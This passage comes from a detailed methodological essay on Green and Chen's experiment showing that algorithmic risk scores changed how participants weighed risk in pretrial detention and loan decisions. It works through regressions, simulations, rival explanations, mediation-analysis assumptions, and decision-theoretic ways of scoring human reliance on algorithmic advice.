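Here r is perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so 30% is 3. S is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 otherwise. The model also allowed for some participants being stricter than others, for some defendants faring better or worse than their perceived risk would suggest, and for changes over the 30 decisions.

If the score had changed only what participants predicted, the coefficients on both terms containing S would have been close to zero, and the same perceived risk would have led to the same chance of detention in both groups. A positive coefficient on S alone would mean that participants became more severe even towards defendants they thought harmless, while a positive coefficient on r × S would mean that each extra point of perceived risk had more influence on the decision to detain.

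Setting S to 0 and then to 1 gives one equation for each group:

- without the score: log-odds = −2.74 + 0.60r
- with the score: log-odds = −3.88 + 0.87r

To turn log-odds into a chance, divide 1 by 1 + e^(−log-odds). Here are the results for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and another with 60%:

| Perceived risk | Log-odds without score | Chance of detention | Log-odds with score | Chance of detention |
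|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.74 + 1.80 = −0.94 | 28% | −3.88 + 2.61 = −1.27 | 22% |
| 60% | −2.74 + 3.60 = 0.86 | 70% | −3.88 + 5.22 = 1.34 | 79% |

So at the same perceived risk, participants who saw the score were more lenient towards the first defendant and harsher towards the second. The two equations give the same answer when −2.74 + 0.60r = −3.88 + 0.87r, which is when r is about 4.2. Seeing the score made detention less likely below a perceived risk of about 42% and more likely above it.

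Green and Chen describe this as greater sensitivity to risk. Each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The perceived risk at which participants were equally likely to detain or release someone hardly changed, from about 46% to 45%. They applied roughly the same cut-off more consistently, rather than becoming more severe at every level of risk. By contrast, the cut-off of the hypothetical judge in the first section fell from 40% to 25%.

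According to the equations, the chance of detention without a score is 42% at a perceived risk of 40% and 56% at 50%. A score could therefore produce the whole difference in the opening example by raising perceived risk ten points, with no change in risk weighting. The actual score had a smaller effect on average, lowering perceived risk from 40.6% to 38.9%, while detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1%.

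Slightly more lenient predictions could have led to the change in average decisions, but the results for individual defendants fit that explanation less well. Perceived risk fell for 54% of the defendants, but only 59% of those became less likely to be detained. Some mismatch is expected because each defendant's averages contain chance variation. The regression is better evidence because it combines all the decisions, though a steeper line could also have other causes, such as greater confidence in the estimate.

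### The loan result

The score's effects on predictions and decisions differed much more clearly in the loan setting. Participants without the score estimated the risk of default at 38.5% on average, although only 15.3% of these applicants had defaulted. With the score, the average estimate fell to 24.3%, and accuracy on the 0 to 1 scale rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Yet the rejection rate was 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that chance could explain.

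An evaluator who recorded only the decisions would have concluded that the score did almost nothing. Recording the predictions as well showed that perceived risk fell for 92% of the applicants, but only about half of those applicants became less likely to be rejected. The lack of change in decisions therefore needs explaining, because people who think applicants are much safer should reject fewer of them.

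Green and Chen's regression for loans gives these equations, with r again in tens of points:

- without the score: log-odds of rejection = −4.15 + 0.60r
- with the score: log-odds of rejection = −3.41 + 0.65r

The small difference between 0.60 and 0.65 could be chance, so there is no clear sign that participants became more sensitive to each extra point of risk. The main change is in the starting level. Seeing the score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at a given perceived risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, for example, the chance of rejection rose from 9% to 19%. The perceived risk at which rejection became as likely as approval fell from about 69% to 52%. This behavior is much closer to that of the hypothetical judge who became more cautious when she began seeing percentages.

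Putting the average perceived risks into the equations shows how the two effects cancelled out:

1. At 38.5%, the average without the score, the first equation gives a 14% chance of rejection.
2. At 24.3%, the average with the score, the first equation gives 6%. This is what would happen if the score had changed only predictions.
3. At 24.3%, the second equation gives 14% again, because participants who saw the score tolerated less risk.

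These figures are lower than the actual rejection rates because they describe a typical participant judging a typical applicant. The actual rates also include some very strict participants and some applicants whom people disliked for other reasons, which raises the average. The pattern is still the same, with a large fall in perceived risk and almost no change in rejections.

It is unclear why the score had different effects in the two settings. Green and Chen suggest that people already expect pretrial decisions to be about risk, so the score strengthened an existing habit. For a government loan, people may think less about risk until they see a percentage. Green and Chen did not test this idea, and the settings differed in many other ways, including how often the bad outcome happened and how much participants had overestimated its frequency.

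Fear of blame could also make decision-makers change their priorities when they receive advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) gives the example of a judge who worries about the repercussions of releasing someone whom an algorithm recommends jailing. She may follow the recommendation even when she has private information that the defendant is safe. Fear of blame can hardly explain Green and Chen's results, because their participants saw scores without recommendations and faced no consequences for ignoring them. In a real court or agency, though, it could add to any effect of the score itself.

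### Simulating the missing combination

The experiment shows how people predict and decide with and without the score. To measure how much the change in weighting matters, Green and Chen also needed to know how people would decide if they predicted with the score but weighed risk as they do without it. No participant was in that position, so the researchers simulated it.

The researchers first fitted two models, one of the average prediction about each case and one of the share of participants who would detain the defendant or reject the applicant. Both models covered participants with and without the score. The researchers then applied the models to 4,375 defendants and 4,231 loan applicants whom participants had not judged. For each person, they calculated the perceived risk with the score and entered it into the decision model twice, first based on how participants decided without the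 score and then on how they decided with it. The difference between the two results is their estimate of how the change in weighting affected decisions.

For loans, the simulated rejection rate was 22.2% when the score affected neither participants' predictions nor how they made decisions, 14.9% when it affected only their predictions, and 23.2% when it affected both. The change in how participants made decisions therefore added 8.3 percentage points to the rejection rate, which more than offset the 7.3-point fall that better predictions alone would have produced.

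The size of this effect depends on the perceived risk at which one measures it. In the equations for a typical participant, the shift in decisions adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of rejection at a perceived risk of 24.3%, but about 15 at 38.5%. Green and Chen used the lower risks that participants perceived after seeing the score. This suits their purpose because an agency that adopts the tool will get the changes in predictions and decisions together.

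In the pretrial simulation, better predictions alone made no clear difference to detention. The change in how participants decided then reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

The crossing point at 42% helps explain why. The score made participants more lenient when perceived risk was below that point and harsher when it was above. With the score, perceived risk averaged 35.7% for white defendants and 40.7% for black defendants, so black defendants were more often above the crossing point. A decision-maker who gives risk more weight will widen a racial gap in detention whenever one group has a higher perceived risk, even if she treats people with the same risk alike.

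However, the weight participants gave to risk may not account for all of the 1.9 points. Green and Chen's simulation also allowed the score to change how participants responded to a defendant's race, age, offence and record at a given level of perceived risk. The figure therefore includes every change in how participants made decisions, apart from the change in their predictions.

Whether the pretrial change was harmful depends on one's values. It lowered detention and reduced the share of cases in which participants detained someone who would not have violated, from 27.4% to 24.2%. Green and Chen emphasise the racial gap, but someone who cares most about the total number of people in jail might welcome the result. The loan result is easier to criticise, because the change made participants reject more people who would have repaid and worked against the programme's purpose of lending to people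 whom banks turn away.

The simulation makes these estimates look more certain than they are. Green and Chen ran it 1,000 times and report p-values below 0.001, but every run used the same fitted models. The runs differed only in the random draws that turned each person's probability into a decision, so the p-values do not account for how the models might have differed with other participants. The main evidence that the score changed decisions is the regression on the participants' actual choices. The simulation converts that change into numbers of people.

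### What participants reported

After the decision task, Green and Chen asked participants how a judge or loan officer should balance the competing aims, by dividing 100 points among four of them. If the score had consciously changed people's priorities, those who saw it should have given more points to the aims connected with risk. They did not:

| Aim | Points without score | Points with score |
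|---|---|---|
| Pretrial: incapacitation (keeping the defendant from offending) | 30.9 | 29.9 |
| Pretrial: the defendant's freedom | 25.8 | 26.7 |
| Loans: likelihood of repayment | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| Loans: equity | 21.5 | 22.6 |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The other aims, such as rehabilitation for defendants and economic development for loans, showed no clear difference either. When asked separately, participants who had seen the score supported basing decisions on risk less than those who had not, in both settings. Yet in the loan setting they were less willing to accept any given level of risk, and in the pretrial setting their decisions about whom to detain depended more on risk.

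Green and Chen infer that participants did not realise the score had affected them. That is plausible, but the points question was about what officials *should* value, not how participants had reached their own decisions. People can hold steady views about the right balance and still depart from them when they see a percentage. Either way, an agency could not rely on asking its staff whether a new tool had changed their priorities, because they might sincerely say no when their decisions had changed.

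## Does the separation survive its objections?

Green and Chen infer that seeing a score changes how people weigh risk, because participants who saw one made different decisions at the same perceived risk. But each perceived risk was an average of other participants' predictions. If that average matches the deciders' own perceptions less closely in one group than in the other, the regression can show a change in weighting where none took place. Green and Chen respond to four rival explanations in an appendix, and their published figures allow rough checks on some others. These checks can only illustrate how large a distortion could be, because measuring it would require the participants' individual answers.

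### Deciders who ignore the score

In the loan setting, the score cut average perceived risk by about 14 points, but rejections did not change. This could also happen if the deciders had ignored the score. They had less reason to use it because they got no bonus, whereas predictors earned one for accuracy and could copy the percentage on the screen. People may also make worse use of the same information when they answer yes or no. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* put Fogliato and colleagues' two kinds of question on the same pay scale and found that participants did better when they answered with percentages.

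Green and Chen reply that this explanation would only work if the score changed the two groups' perceptions of risk in opposite directions. Perceived risk fell for 92% of the applicants, yet for almost half of those applicants, the rejection rate was higher among participants who saw the score. Green and Chen accept that participants making decisions might react more weakly than those making predictions, but find it implausible that the same score would lower one group's estimate of an applicant's risk and raise the other's.

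This reply fails because chance would produce about the same split. Each applicant received about 41 decisions with the score and 41 without it. At a rejection rate near 22%, the difference between two samples of that size has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 9 percentage points. If every decider had ignored the score, roughly half the applicants would still have had a lower rejection rate with it. Among the applicants whose perceived risk fell, 52.0% had a lower rejection rate with the score.

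Comparing applicants with each other shows more clearly that deciders used the score. Green and Chen plotted the change in each applicant's rejection rate against the change in perceived risk and fitted a straight line, which had a slope of 0.42. So if the score lowered perceived risk by ten points more for one applicant than for another, the first applicant's rejection rate fell by about 4 points relative to the second's. If deciders had ignored the score, the slope would have been near zero, because different people made the predictions and the decisions, so their chance errors should have been unrelated.

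The same line counts against the milder idea that deciders used the score half-heartedly. If they had moved only half as far as predictors for every applicant, or any other fraction as far, an applicant whose perceived risk the score left unchanged would face the same chance of rejection as before. On the fitted line, rejections rise by 2.8 points when perceived risk falls by ten points, and by about 7 points when perceived risk stays the same, a rise that weak attention to the score cannot produce.

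A different version of the objection is harder to dismiss. A participant with no idea how often such loans fail may answer 40% because it is near the middle of the scale, while one who sees many low scores learns the usual range and answers within it. Seeing the scores would then lower the stated estimates for nearly every applicant but change opinions about which applicants are riskier much less. Deciders never have to state a percentage, so this effect would not reduce their rejections. They would still be more likely to reject applicants whose scores are high relative to the rest, which would produce the positive slope. This account fits the loan figures without any change in weighting, and Green and Chen's design cannot rule it out.

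Inattention could distort the pretrial result in another way. Without the score, an earlier missed court date added 27.8 points to a defendant's perceived risk, far more than any other fact in the profile. With the score, it added 20.4. Suppose that, when deciding on detention, people who saw the score still treated a missed date as worth 27.8 points. In the regression, the same difference in detention would then correspond to a smaller difference in perceived risk. If nothing else in the profile mattered, the fitted slope would rise from 0.60 to 0.60 × 27.8 ÷ 20.4, or 0.82, with no change in weighting.

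The real distortion must be smaller, because participants took some account of the score and gave more weight to age and earlier arrests when they saw it. But it is in the same direction as the rise to 0.87 that Green and Chen report.

### Noise in the averages

Each perceived risk is an average of about 18 predictions, with a standard error of 5.2 points. Random errors in these averages flatten a fitted slope. Some defendants get a high average only because their predictors happened to be pessimistic, and the people who decide about them do not share that error. If the averages were noisier in the group without the score, that group's slope would be flatter for this reason alone.

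Noise flattens a slope by an amount that depends on the measurement's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects real differences. With a reliability of 0.8, a true slope of 1 would be measured as roughly 0.8. For noise to explain the whole pretrial rise in slope from 0.60 to 0.87, reliability in the group without the score would have to be as low as 0.69 (0.60 ÷ 0.87), even if the other group's averages contained no noise.

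The published figures show that it was higher:

1. A missed court date added 27.8 points and applied to 31.7% of the defendants. A fact that applies to a share p of cases and moves a number by d points contributes d² × p × (1 − p) to the variance. Here that is 27.8² × 0.317 × 0.683, or about 167.
2. Noise contributes 5.2², or about 27.
3. Reliability is therefore at least 167 ÷ (167 + 27), or about 0.86.

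This is a minimum because arrests, convictions and the type of offence also create real differences. Correcting for a reliability of 0.86 would raise the slope from 0.60 to 0.70, leaving most of the gap unexplained.

A retest suggests even less noise. Before the main experiment, Green and Chen repeated a trial from December 2019 with 250 participants to check whether the pandemic had changed how crowd workers behaved. The average predictions about the same 100 defendants had a correlation of 0.94 between the two trials, which is also their reliability if both trials were equally noisy. The correlation for detention rates was 0.97. This is the only repetition they report, and because both trials used the same method, it supports the stability of the results more than the inference from them.

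In the loan setting, noise would bias the estimate against Green and Chen's own conclusion. Participants who saw the score perceived lower risk, and the regression has to adjust for this. If noise makes the slope too flat, the adjustment is too small, and so is the estimated shift towards rejection.

Noise has a much larger effect on the lines that compare changes. Each change is the difference between two noisy averages, with a standard error of about 7.4 points. In the pretrial setting, the average change of 1.6 points equalled 0.19 standard deviations, so the changes had a standard deviation of only about 8.4 points, and roughly three quarters of their variance was noise. Green and Chen read the pretrial slope of 0.23 as a sign that decisions hardly follow predictions, but correcting for the noise would raise it to about 1. The equation for participants without the score implies a slope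 between 1 and 1.5 for defendants of middling risk. The pretrial line is therefore poor evidence that the score changed how participants weighed risk. The loan slope of 0.42 is probably too flat for the same reason.

### Disagreement around the average

People also disagree about the same defendant. Individual predictions had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so when the average was 40%, many participants predicted 20% or 60%. Deciders presumably disagreed as well, and seeing the same number should bring their opinions closer together.

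That alone would steepen the slope. Suppose every participant detains anyone whose risk they estimate at above 45%, with or without the score, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 26 points without the score and 18 with it. Those two standard deviations are invented, though they average 22. The table compares the resulting detention rates with those from Green and Chen's equations.

| Average perceived risk | Imagined, no score | Imagined, score | Equations, no score | Equations, score |
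|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 29% | 35% | 30% |
| 55% | 65% | 71% | 64% | 71% |

The match is very close, even though every simulated participant kept the same cut-off throughout. When people's estimates of risk differ less, fewer people mistakenly place a defendant with a 35% risk above the cut-off or one with a 55% risk below it.

The example exaggerates the effect in two ways. First, it counts all disagreement between participants, but the regression already allows for some participants rating everyone higher than others do, so only disagreement about particular defendants should count. Second, it assumes a sharp cut-off, which real people don't apply, and a softer rule makes the spread of opinion matter less. Green and Chen could largely settle the question by comparing the spread of predictions with and without the score, but they publish one average for both.

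Their appendix considers whether the score added random noise to decisions. They rule this out because detention fell by more than chance would explain, and because changes in decisions partly tracked changes in predictions. But a score that *removes* noise would pass both tests. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, explains all its key findings with a model of this kind, in which the tool makes a worker's perception of risk less noisy but does not change the worker's aims.

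Less disagreement can't explain the loan result, however. Average perceived risk there was well below the level at which participants rejected half of applicants. Less disagreement would have left fewer individual estimates above that level, so rejections at a given perceived risk should have fallen, but the odds of rejection doubled.

### Confidence and the meaning of weighting

The score may also have made participants more confident in their estimates. Someone who estimates a defendant's risk at 20% but doubts her estimate may hesitate to release him, and seeing a similar score could remove that hesitation. Green and Chen accept that this would produce the pretrial pattern of more lenience at low risk and more severity at high risk. But they argue that it would not produce the loan pattern, because being more certain that an applicant will repay is no reason to reject him. They also asked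 participants at the end to rate their confidence from 1 to 7, and found no clear difference between those who had seen the score and those who had not.

The loan argument is sound for loans but only weakly supports the pretrial result, because the score had a different effect in pretrial cases, and Green and Chen suggest that people approach the two settings differently. The confidence question doesn't help much either. Deciders answered it once, after all the cases, and it was about their decisions, so they could have been surer of a defendant's risk without being surer that jail was right.

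Green and Chen add that the distinction hardly matters, because either way perceived risk counts for more in who goes to jail. That is true for the defendant, but the distinction matters a good deal to a legislature, because supporters of these tools want decision-makers to rely more on a better estimate, while critics fear that they will care less about liberty.

Decision theory offers a way to tell the two apart. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess start with a judge who wants to avoid two mistakes. Jailing a defendant who would have caused no trouble has a cost of a, and releasing one who then misses court or offends has a cost of b. She does best by jailing anyone whose risk is above

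cut-off = a ÷ (a + b)

With weights of 9 and 11, for instance, the cut-off is 45%. On this theory, changing the weights moves the cut-off. If a judge merely applies the same cut-off more consistently, the judge's values have not changed.

By that standard the pretrial score changed almost nothing, since the cut-off hardly moved. The loan cut-off fell from about 69% without the score to 52% with it. By the formula, participants without the score treated refusing a good borrower as about 2.2 times as bad as approving a defaulter, while participants with the score treated the two as roughly equal. That would be a real change in values, but the 52% is uncertain because it is extrapolated beyond nearly all the data. About 97% of the perceived risks with the score were at or below 46%.

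McLaughlin and Spiess also describe a process that could steepen the pretrial slope without greater confidence. They treat a risk score as implied advice and add a penalty for mistakes made against it, so a high score lowers the judge's cut-off and a low one raises it. If wrongly releasing someone against a high score adds a penalty of 10, the cut-off falls from 45% to 9 ÷ (9 + 11 + 10), or 30%. Defendants with high scores fare worse, those with low scores fare better, and the average cut-off can stay about the same. The penalty could come from fear of blame, or from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, if people take the algorithm's advice as their starting point. The algorithm would still be changing decisions, but because people defer to it rather than because they care more about risk.

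The score may also have changed how participants saw the benefits they weighed against the risk, such as the good that a loan does. Green and Chen think this is unlikely, and they rightly say that the practical result would be similar anyway. Their design can't distinguish caring more about default from caring less about housing, but better predictions would not explain either change.

### What mediation analysis has to assume

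The score itself changes perceived risk, which raises a more general difficulty. Statisticians call such an intermediate variable a mediator. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) sets out what researchers must assume to separate the part of an effect that runs through a mediator from the rest.

Write Y(S, M) for the rate of rejection, where S is 1 if participants see the score and 0 if they don't, and M is perceived risk. M₀ is the risk they perceive without the score and M₁ the risk they perceive with it. The total effect then splits into two parts:

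- indirect effect, through perceived risk: Y(0, M₁) − Y(0, M₀)
- direct effect, by any other route: Y(1, M₁) − Y(0, M₁)

In Green and Chen's loan simulation, the indirect effect was −7.3 points and the direct effect was +8.3. The problem is that both calculations include Y(0, M₁), a combination Green and Chen had to simulate because no participant was in it.

Randomly assigning the score therefore lets researchers estimate its total effect, but not how much of that effect is direct and how much is indirect. Imai and colleagues show that when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the data from an ordinary experiment are always compatible with an indirect effect of zero, so researchers need a further assumption even to determine its direction.

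The usual assumption, sequential ignorability, is that among people with the same treatment and background, nothing hidden affects both the mediator and the outcome. If the same participants had both predicted and decided, fear of crime might have violated this assumption by making some of them estimate higher risks and also detain more readily at any given risk. Using other people's average risk estimates removes that link, but not links that come from the cases themselves.

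Among participants who didn't see the score, a violent charge raised perceived risk by 3.0 points compared with a drug charge. Among those who did, it lowered perceived risk by about 4.5 points. So at a perceived risk of 40%, the two groups are judging different mixes of defendants. If people want to detain violent defendants partly as punishment, the group with the score will look harsher at low perceived risk, because the score shifted violent defendants toward that range. This example can't explain the pretrial result, which went the other way, but other facts could distort the comparison in other directions.

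In an experiment, unlike in court records, the researcher can adjust for everything the decision-maker knew about a defendant. Participants here knew only the seven facts in the profile, and Green and Chen include those facts in the models behind their simulation. But average perceived risk depends on little except those facts and the score. Once a model fully adjusts for the facts, little variation in perceived risk remains, and the model can separate the effect of perceived risk from the effects of the facts only by assuming that each fact acts in a simple, additive way.

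Averages can also mislead because, as Imai and colleagues point out, a treatment may change the mediator on average, and the mediator may change the outcome on average, without the treatment working through the mediator. Suppose half the participants lower their risk estimates by 20 points when they see a score but decide on grounds other than risk, while the other half decide by risk but ignore the score. The score then lowers perceived risk by ten points on average, and risk affects decisions on average, yet the score changes nobody's decision through risk. A researcher with only the averages would expect fewer rejections, find no drop, and wrongly conclude that the score had made people more cautious. In the loan setting, the 0.42 slope is evidence against a complete split like this one. Researchers would need predictions and decisions from the same people to measure a partial split.

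### Asking one person both questions

The loan and pretrial results have different weak points, so they need different tests. The loan test should mainly check whether a fall in the percentages people state reflects a fall in the risk they act on, while the pretrial test should check whether the score only brings people's estimates closer together.

One option is to ask every participant for both answers in random order. *Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* repeated an earlier study to see whether the order of the mediator and outcome questions matters. It found that the order can change the conclusion about mediation even when the treatment effect is similar, and it usually recommends randomising the order.

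With 30 defendants in a row, randomising the order of decision and prediction for each defendant would not work, because after the first one everyone would know that the risk question was coming. Researchers could instead randomly assign half the participants to make all their decisions and then all their predictions, and the other half to do the reverse. The first group would then make their decisions without any prompt about risk. Comparing those decisions with the second group's would measure the distortion that Simon and Mahan found among jurors.

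A cheaper design would keep Green and Chen's four groups and ask a random subset of the deciders for predictions after their last decision, so that the question could not influence their decisions. If deciders who had seen the score gave the same estimates as the predictors, simple inattention would be a much less plausible explanation. The researchers could also compare individual cut-offs with and without the score, which would test whether the pretrial slope rose only because opinions converged.

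People may shade their later estimates to justify what they have already done. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection with AI advisers, participants said how accurate they expected the AI to be only at the end, after deciding whether to switch to its guess. Because this might have biased their answers, the researchers ran extra sessions in which they asked before showing the AI's guesses and paid participants according to their answers. Stated beliefs were similar either way. This is only mildly reassuring, because it is easier to report an honest opinion of an adviser than an honest estimate of the risk of lending to someone you have just refused. Asking about new cases would reduce the pressure to justify a decision, but it would no longer link each prediction to a decision about the same person.

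Asking for predictions at the end would not show whether the score had merely taught people how to use the percentage scale, because deciders would already have learned that from the 30 scores they had seen. Testing that possibility requires changing perceived risk by some means other than the score.

### Changing perceived risk itself

*Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes giving the mediator's value to some participants and withholding it from others. This identifies the effect of the treatment when the mediator is fixed, but can't by itself identify the indirect effect. When the mediator is risk, though, giving its value again amounts to showing a score. Researchers could attribute the percentage to court statistics instead of an algorithm, but that would test whether the source matters rather than whether a percentage does.

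In what Imai and colleagues call a parallel design, researchers run two experiments, randomising only the treatment in one and both the treatment and the mediator in the other. The design assumes consistency, meaning that people act on a risk the researcher assigns exactly as they would if they had arrived at it themselves. To measure the indirect effect, researchers must also assume that the mediator has the same influence on each person's outcome with and without the treatment. This second assumption fails for the pretrial question, because Green and Chen found that ten points of perceived risk matter more when participants can see the score. Without it, the design gives only a range for the indirect effect, though the range is sometimes narrow enough to show whether the effect is positive or negative.

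In a crossover design, each participant takes part in two rounds. In the first, the researcher assigns the treatment at random and records the mediator and the outcome. In the second, the participant gets the opposite treatment while the researcher holds the mediator at its first value. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with hiring. A researcher could send the real résumés of black applicants to employers, some under the original names and some under names that sound white. The qualifications stay the same, and no employer sees the same résumé twice. Researchers cannot hold a participant's perceived risk fixed in this way once she has seen the score.

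Crossovers also require that the first round not affect answers in the second, but participants in earlier experiments seem to have learned from the scores they saw. Aklin and colleagues suggest interviewing people again weeks later, which costs more. Imai and colleagues cite a survey on immigration in which Hainmueller and Hiscox waited about two weeks and found little carry-over.

The "encouragement" designs of Imai and colleagues, which nudge the mediator in a known direction without trying to fix its value, suit the loan question better. A sentence in the tutorial could tell a random half of the participants that about 15 in every 100 of these borrowers default. Participants without the score had put the average risk at 38.5%, so this should lower estimates sharply, even though participants would see no individual scores. If the sentence lowered estimates as much as the score did, and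 estimates guide decisions as Green and Chen assume in their models, rejections should fall by about 7 points. If estimates fell but rejections did not, the loan result would be due more to how people use percentages than to any new caution.

The nudge would need to affect decisions only through perceived risk, but a sentence about default might also make people think harder about default. It would also need to move everyone's estimate in the same direction, but a participant who had expected only 5 in 100 to default would raise her estimate while others lowered theirs. Asking some participants for their predictions would show how common such people are.

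## How can a decision be scored when there is no single right answer?

A researcher can score predictions by comparing them with outcomes. If participants put the risk of a group of defendants at 30% and about three in ten violate the terms of their release, the estimates were good, whatever anyone thinks about jail. Outcomes alone can't show whether a decision was right. Many judges would release defendants with a 10% risk of missing court, and about one in ten of those defendants will miss it, so a missed court date doesn't prove that the release was a mistake. Even a researcher who knew every defendant's exact risk would have to say how bad it is to jail someone who would have returned to court, compared with releasing someone who doesn't.

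### A price for each error

Call it a wrongful detention when a court jails someone who would not have violated, and a wrongful release when it frees someone who does. Suppose that a wrongful detention counts twice as much as a wrongful release, so that the costs are 2 and 1. For a defendant whose risk is p, the average costs are:

- detain: 2 × (1 − p)
- release: 1 × p

If a wrongful detention counts twice as much as a wrongful release, detention is the better choice when p > 2 × (1 − p), or when p is above two thirds. McLaughlin and Spiess's formula gives the same result. If the two errors count equally, the cut-off is 50%. A defendant with a 60% risk should therefore be released under the first weighting but detained under the second, even though his risk is the same.

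The weight given to each kind of error can also reverse the ranking of two decision-makers. Suppose two judges each decide the same 100 cases, and 30 of the defendants would commit a violation if released.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants detained | 33 | 11 |
| Wrongful detentions | 15 | 5 |
| Wrongful releases | 12 | 24 |
| Total cost, equal costs | 27 | 29 |
| Total cost, wrongful detention counts double | 42 | 34 |

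Judge A does better when wrongful detentions and wrongful releases count equally, and Judge B does better when a wrongful detention counts twice as much. They tie when it counts 1.2 times as much. A researcher who reports accuracy, the share of decisions that turned out right (73% for A and 71% for B), has weighted the two errors equally, usually without saying so.

Green and Chen put "accuracy" in quotation marks when they apply it to decisions, because risk was only one of the things their participants had to consider. Their figures are still useful if the two kinds of error are kept apart. Subtracting wrongful detentions or refusals from all errors leaves the wrongful releases or approvals. As shares of all decisions, these are:

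| | Wrongful detentions or refusals | Wrongful releases or approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial, no score | 26.9% | 16.4% |
| Pretrial, score shown | 24.4% | 17.2% |
| Loans, no score | 17.3% | 10.5% |
| Loans, score shown | 18.5% | 11.0% |

In the pretrial setting, the score prevented 2.5 wrongful detentions per hundred decisions and added 0.8 wrongful releases, an increase that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures favor using the score if a wrongful release is less than about three times as bad as a wrongful detention. In the loan setting, both kinds of error became more common, though the rise in bad approvals could also be due to chance. On these figures, the score does not look helpful for loans, however the two errors are weighted.

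In the loan simulation, the change in risk weighting alone raised wrongful refusals from 11.5% to 18.1% and lowered approvals of people who defaulted from 12.9% to 11.2%. Participants turned away about four more good borrowers for each default they avoided. Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on whether one considers a default more than about four times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

### What participants must know before anyone calls them biased

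Many researchers measure an algorithm's effect on decisions and then conclude that participants relied on it too much or decided badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that this conclusion is justified only if an ideally rational participant could have solved the task with the information provided. If a forecast gives a good reason to carry an umbrella, carrying one is the right decision even if the day stays dry. Researchers should therefore compare participants' decisions with the best possible response to the forecast, not with the weather that followed.

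To work out that response, a participant needs to know the available choices, the possible outcomes and the score for each combination of the two. She also needs enough information to judge how likely each outcome is in the case she sees. Researchers can tell her how common each outcome is, let her practise on cases with known outcomes, or show her the probability itself.

One example is a choice about booking a flight that may be delayed. A participant who books earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses a dollar if it is late. A participant who doesn't book loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. These payoffs make booking the right choice whenever the risk of delay is below about 36%. If the payoffs weren't specified, booking at a 40% risk couldn't be scored as a mistake, because the participant might mind missing the trip more than arriving late.

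Once participants have this information, a researcher can start to ask where they went wrong. They may have misjudged how common delays are, misread the display, combined the two badly, or chosen poorly given what they believed. They may also have misunderstood the task, which is hard to rule out. Hullman and colleagues add that researchers should score answers by the same rule they used to pay participants. They make an exception for estimates collected under a rule that rewards honesty, such as the Brier score, because researchers can safely rescore honest estimates under another rule.

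To see how often researchers meet this standard, they examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021, sampled from an existing survey of the field. They recorded whether the task had a true answer, whether the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, and whether participants had enough information to find the best response. They also recorded whether payment and grading followed the same rule, and whether all participants earned the same regardless of their answers. Two team members divided the studies and discussed the difficult ones, but many studies were classified by only one person.

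The standard applied to 39 studies, all of which criticised people's decisions in some way. Only 10 gave participants enough information, 7 in every condition and 3 in some. Another 25 did not, and 4 reported too little to tell. Only 7 of the 39 consistently used the same rule to pay participants and to grade their decisions, and only 4 of those 7 also gave enough information in every condition.

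Some of the classifications are debatable. Hullman and colleagues excluded Dressel and Farid's study because they judged that the standard didn't apply to it, but they included Lin and colleagues' replication, even though both studies asked for predictions with known outcomes. They also accepted a flat fee as a clear scoring rule, so a study could pass even if participants' answers didn't affect their pay. *Disparate Interactions* met the requirement on information but not the requirement to use one rule throughout. These doubts could change the count by a few studies, but most studies in the field would still fall short.

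Their standard limits what the 2021 experiment can show. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people see election forecasts and say whether they would vote, while their pay depends only on whether their candidate wins. If one display makes people respond more to how close the race is, the researchers can't conclude that it is the better display, because nothing in the task made responding to closeness right or wrong. Similarly, Green and Chen's participants were paid a flat fee and weren't told how serious each error was. The experiment can show that the score made detention depend more steeply on perceived risk, but not that either the steeper or the flatter response was a bias.

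### Relying on advice too much, or on the wrong advice

Predictions are easier to grade when the outcome is known, but even then the usual test of reliance is poor. Under that test, people rely on an algorithm appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo and colleagues point out that this can lead to contradictory conclusions. If people with advice do better than people alone but worse than the algorithm alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet most of their errors may come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they rely on it too much.

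Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as how often a person follows the algorithm when its answer differs from the one she would have given alone. They then compare her score with three others:

- The rational baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the algorithm or always following the person.
- The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks whichever is more likely to be right.
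- The constrained benchmark is the score of the same ideal decision-maker if she must follow the algorithm exactly as often as the real person did.

Suppose a person and an algorithm disagree on 100 yes-or-no predictions. In 50 of the cases the algorithm has an 80% chance of being right, and in the other 50 it has a 40% chance. Always following the algorithm gives 60 correct answers on average and always following the person gives 40, so the baseline is the better of the two, 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the algorithm only in the first 50 cases and gets 70.

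If the real person follows the algorithm in 30 cases chosen at random, she gets 46 right. She would have got 58 right if she had chosen her 30 from the cases where the algorithm is strong. She falls 24 short of the benchmark of 70, 12 because she followed the algorithm too seldom (70 − 58) and 12 because she followed it in the wrong cases (58 − 46). Guo and colleagues call the first shortfall reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, and divide each by the gap between baseline and benchmark so that they can compare studies.

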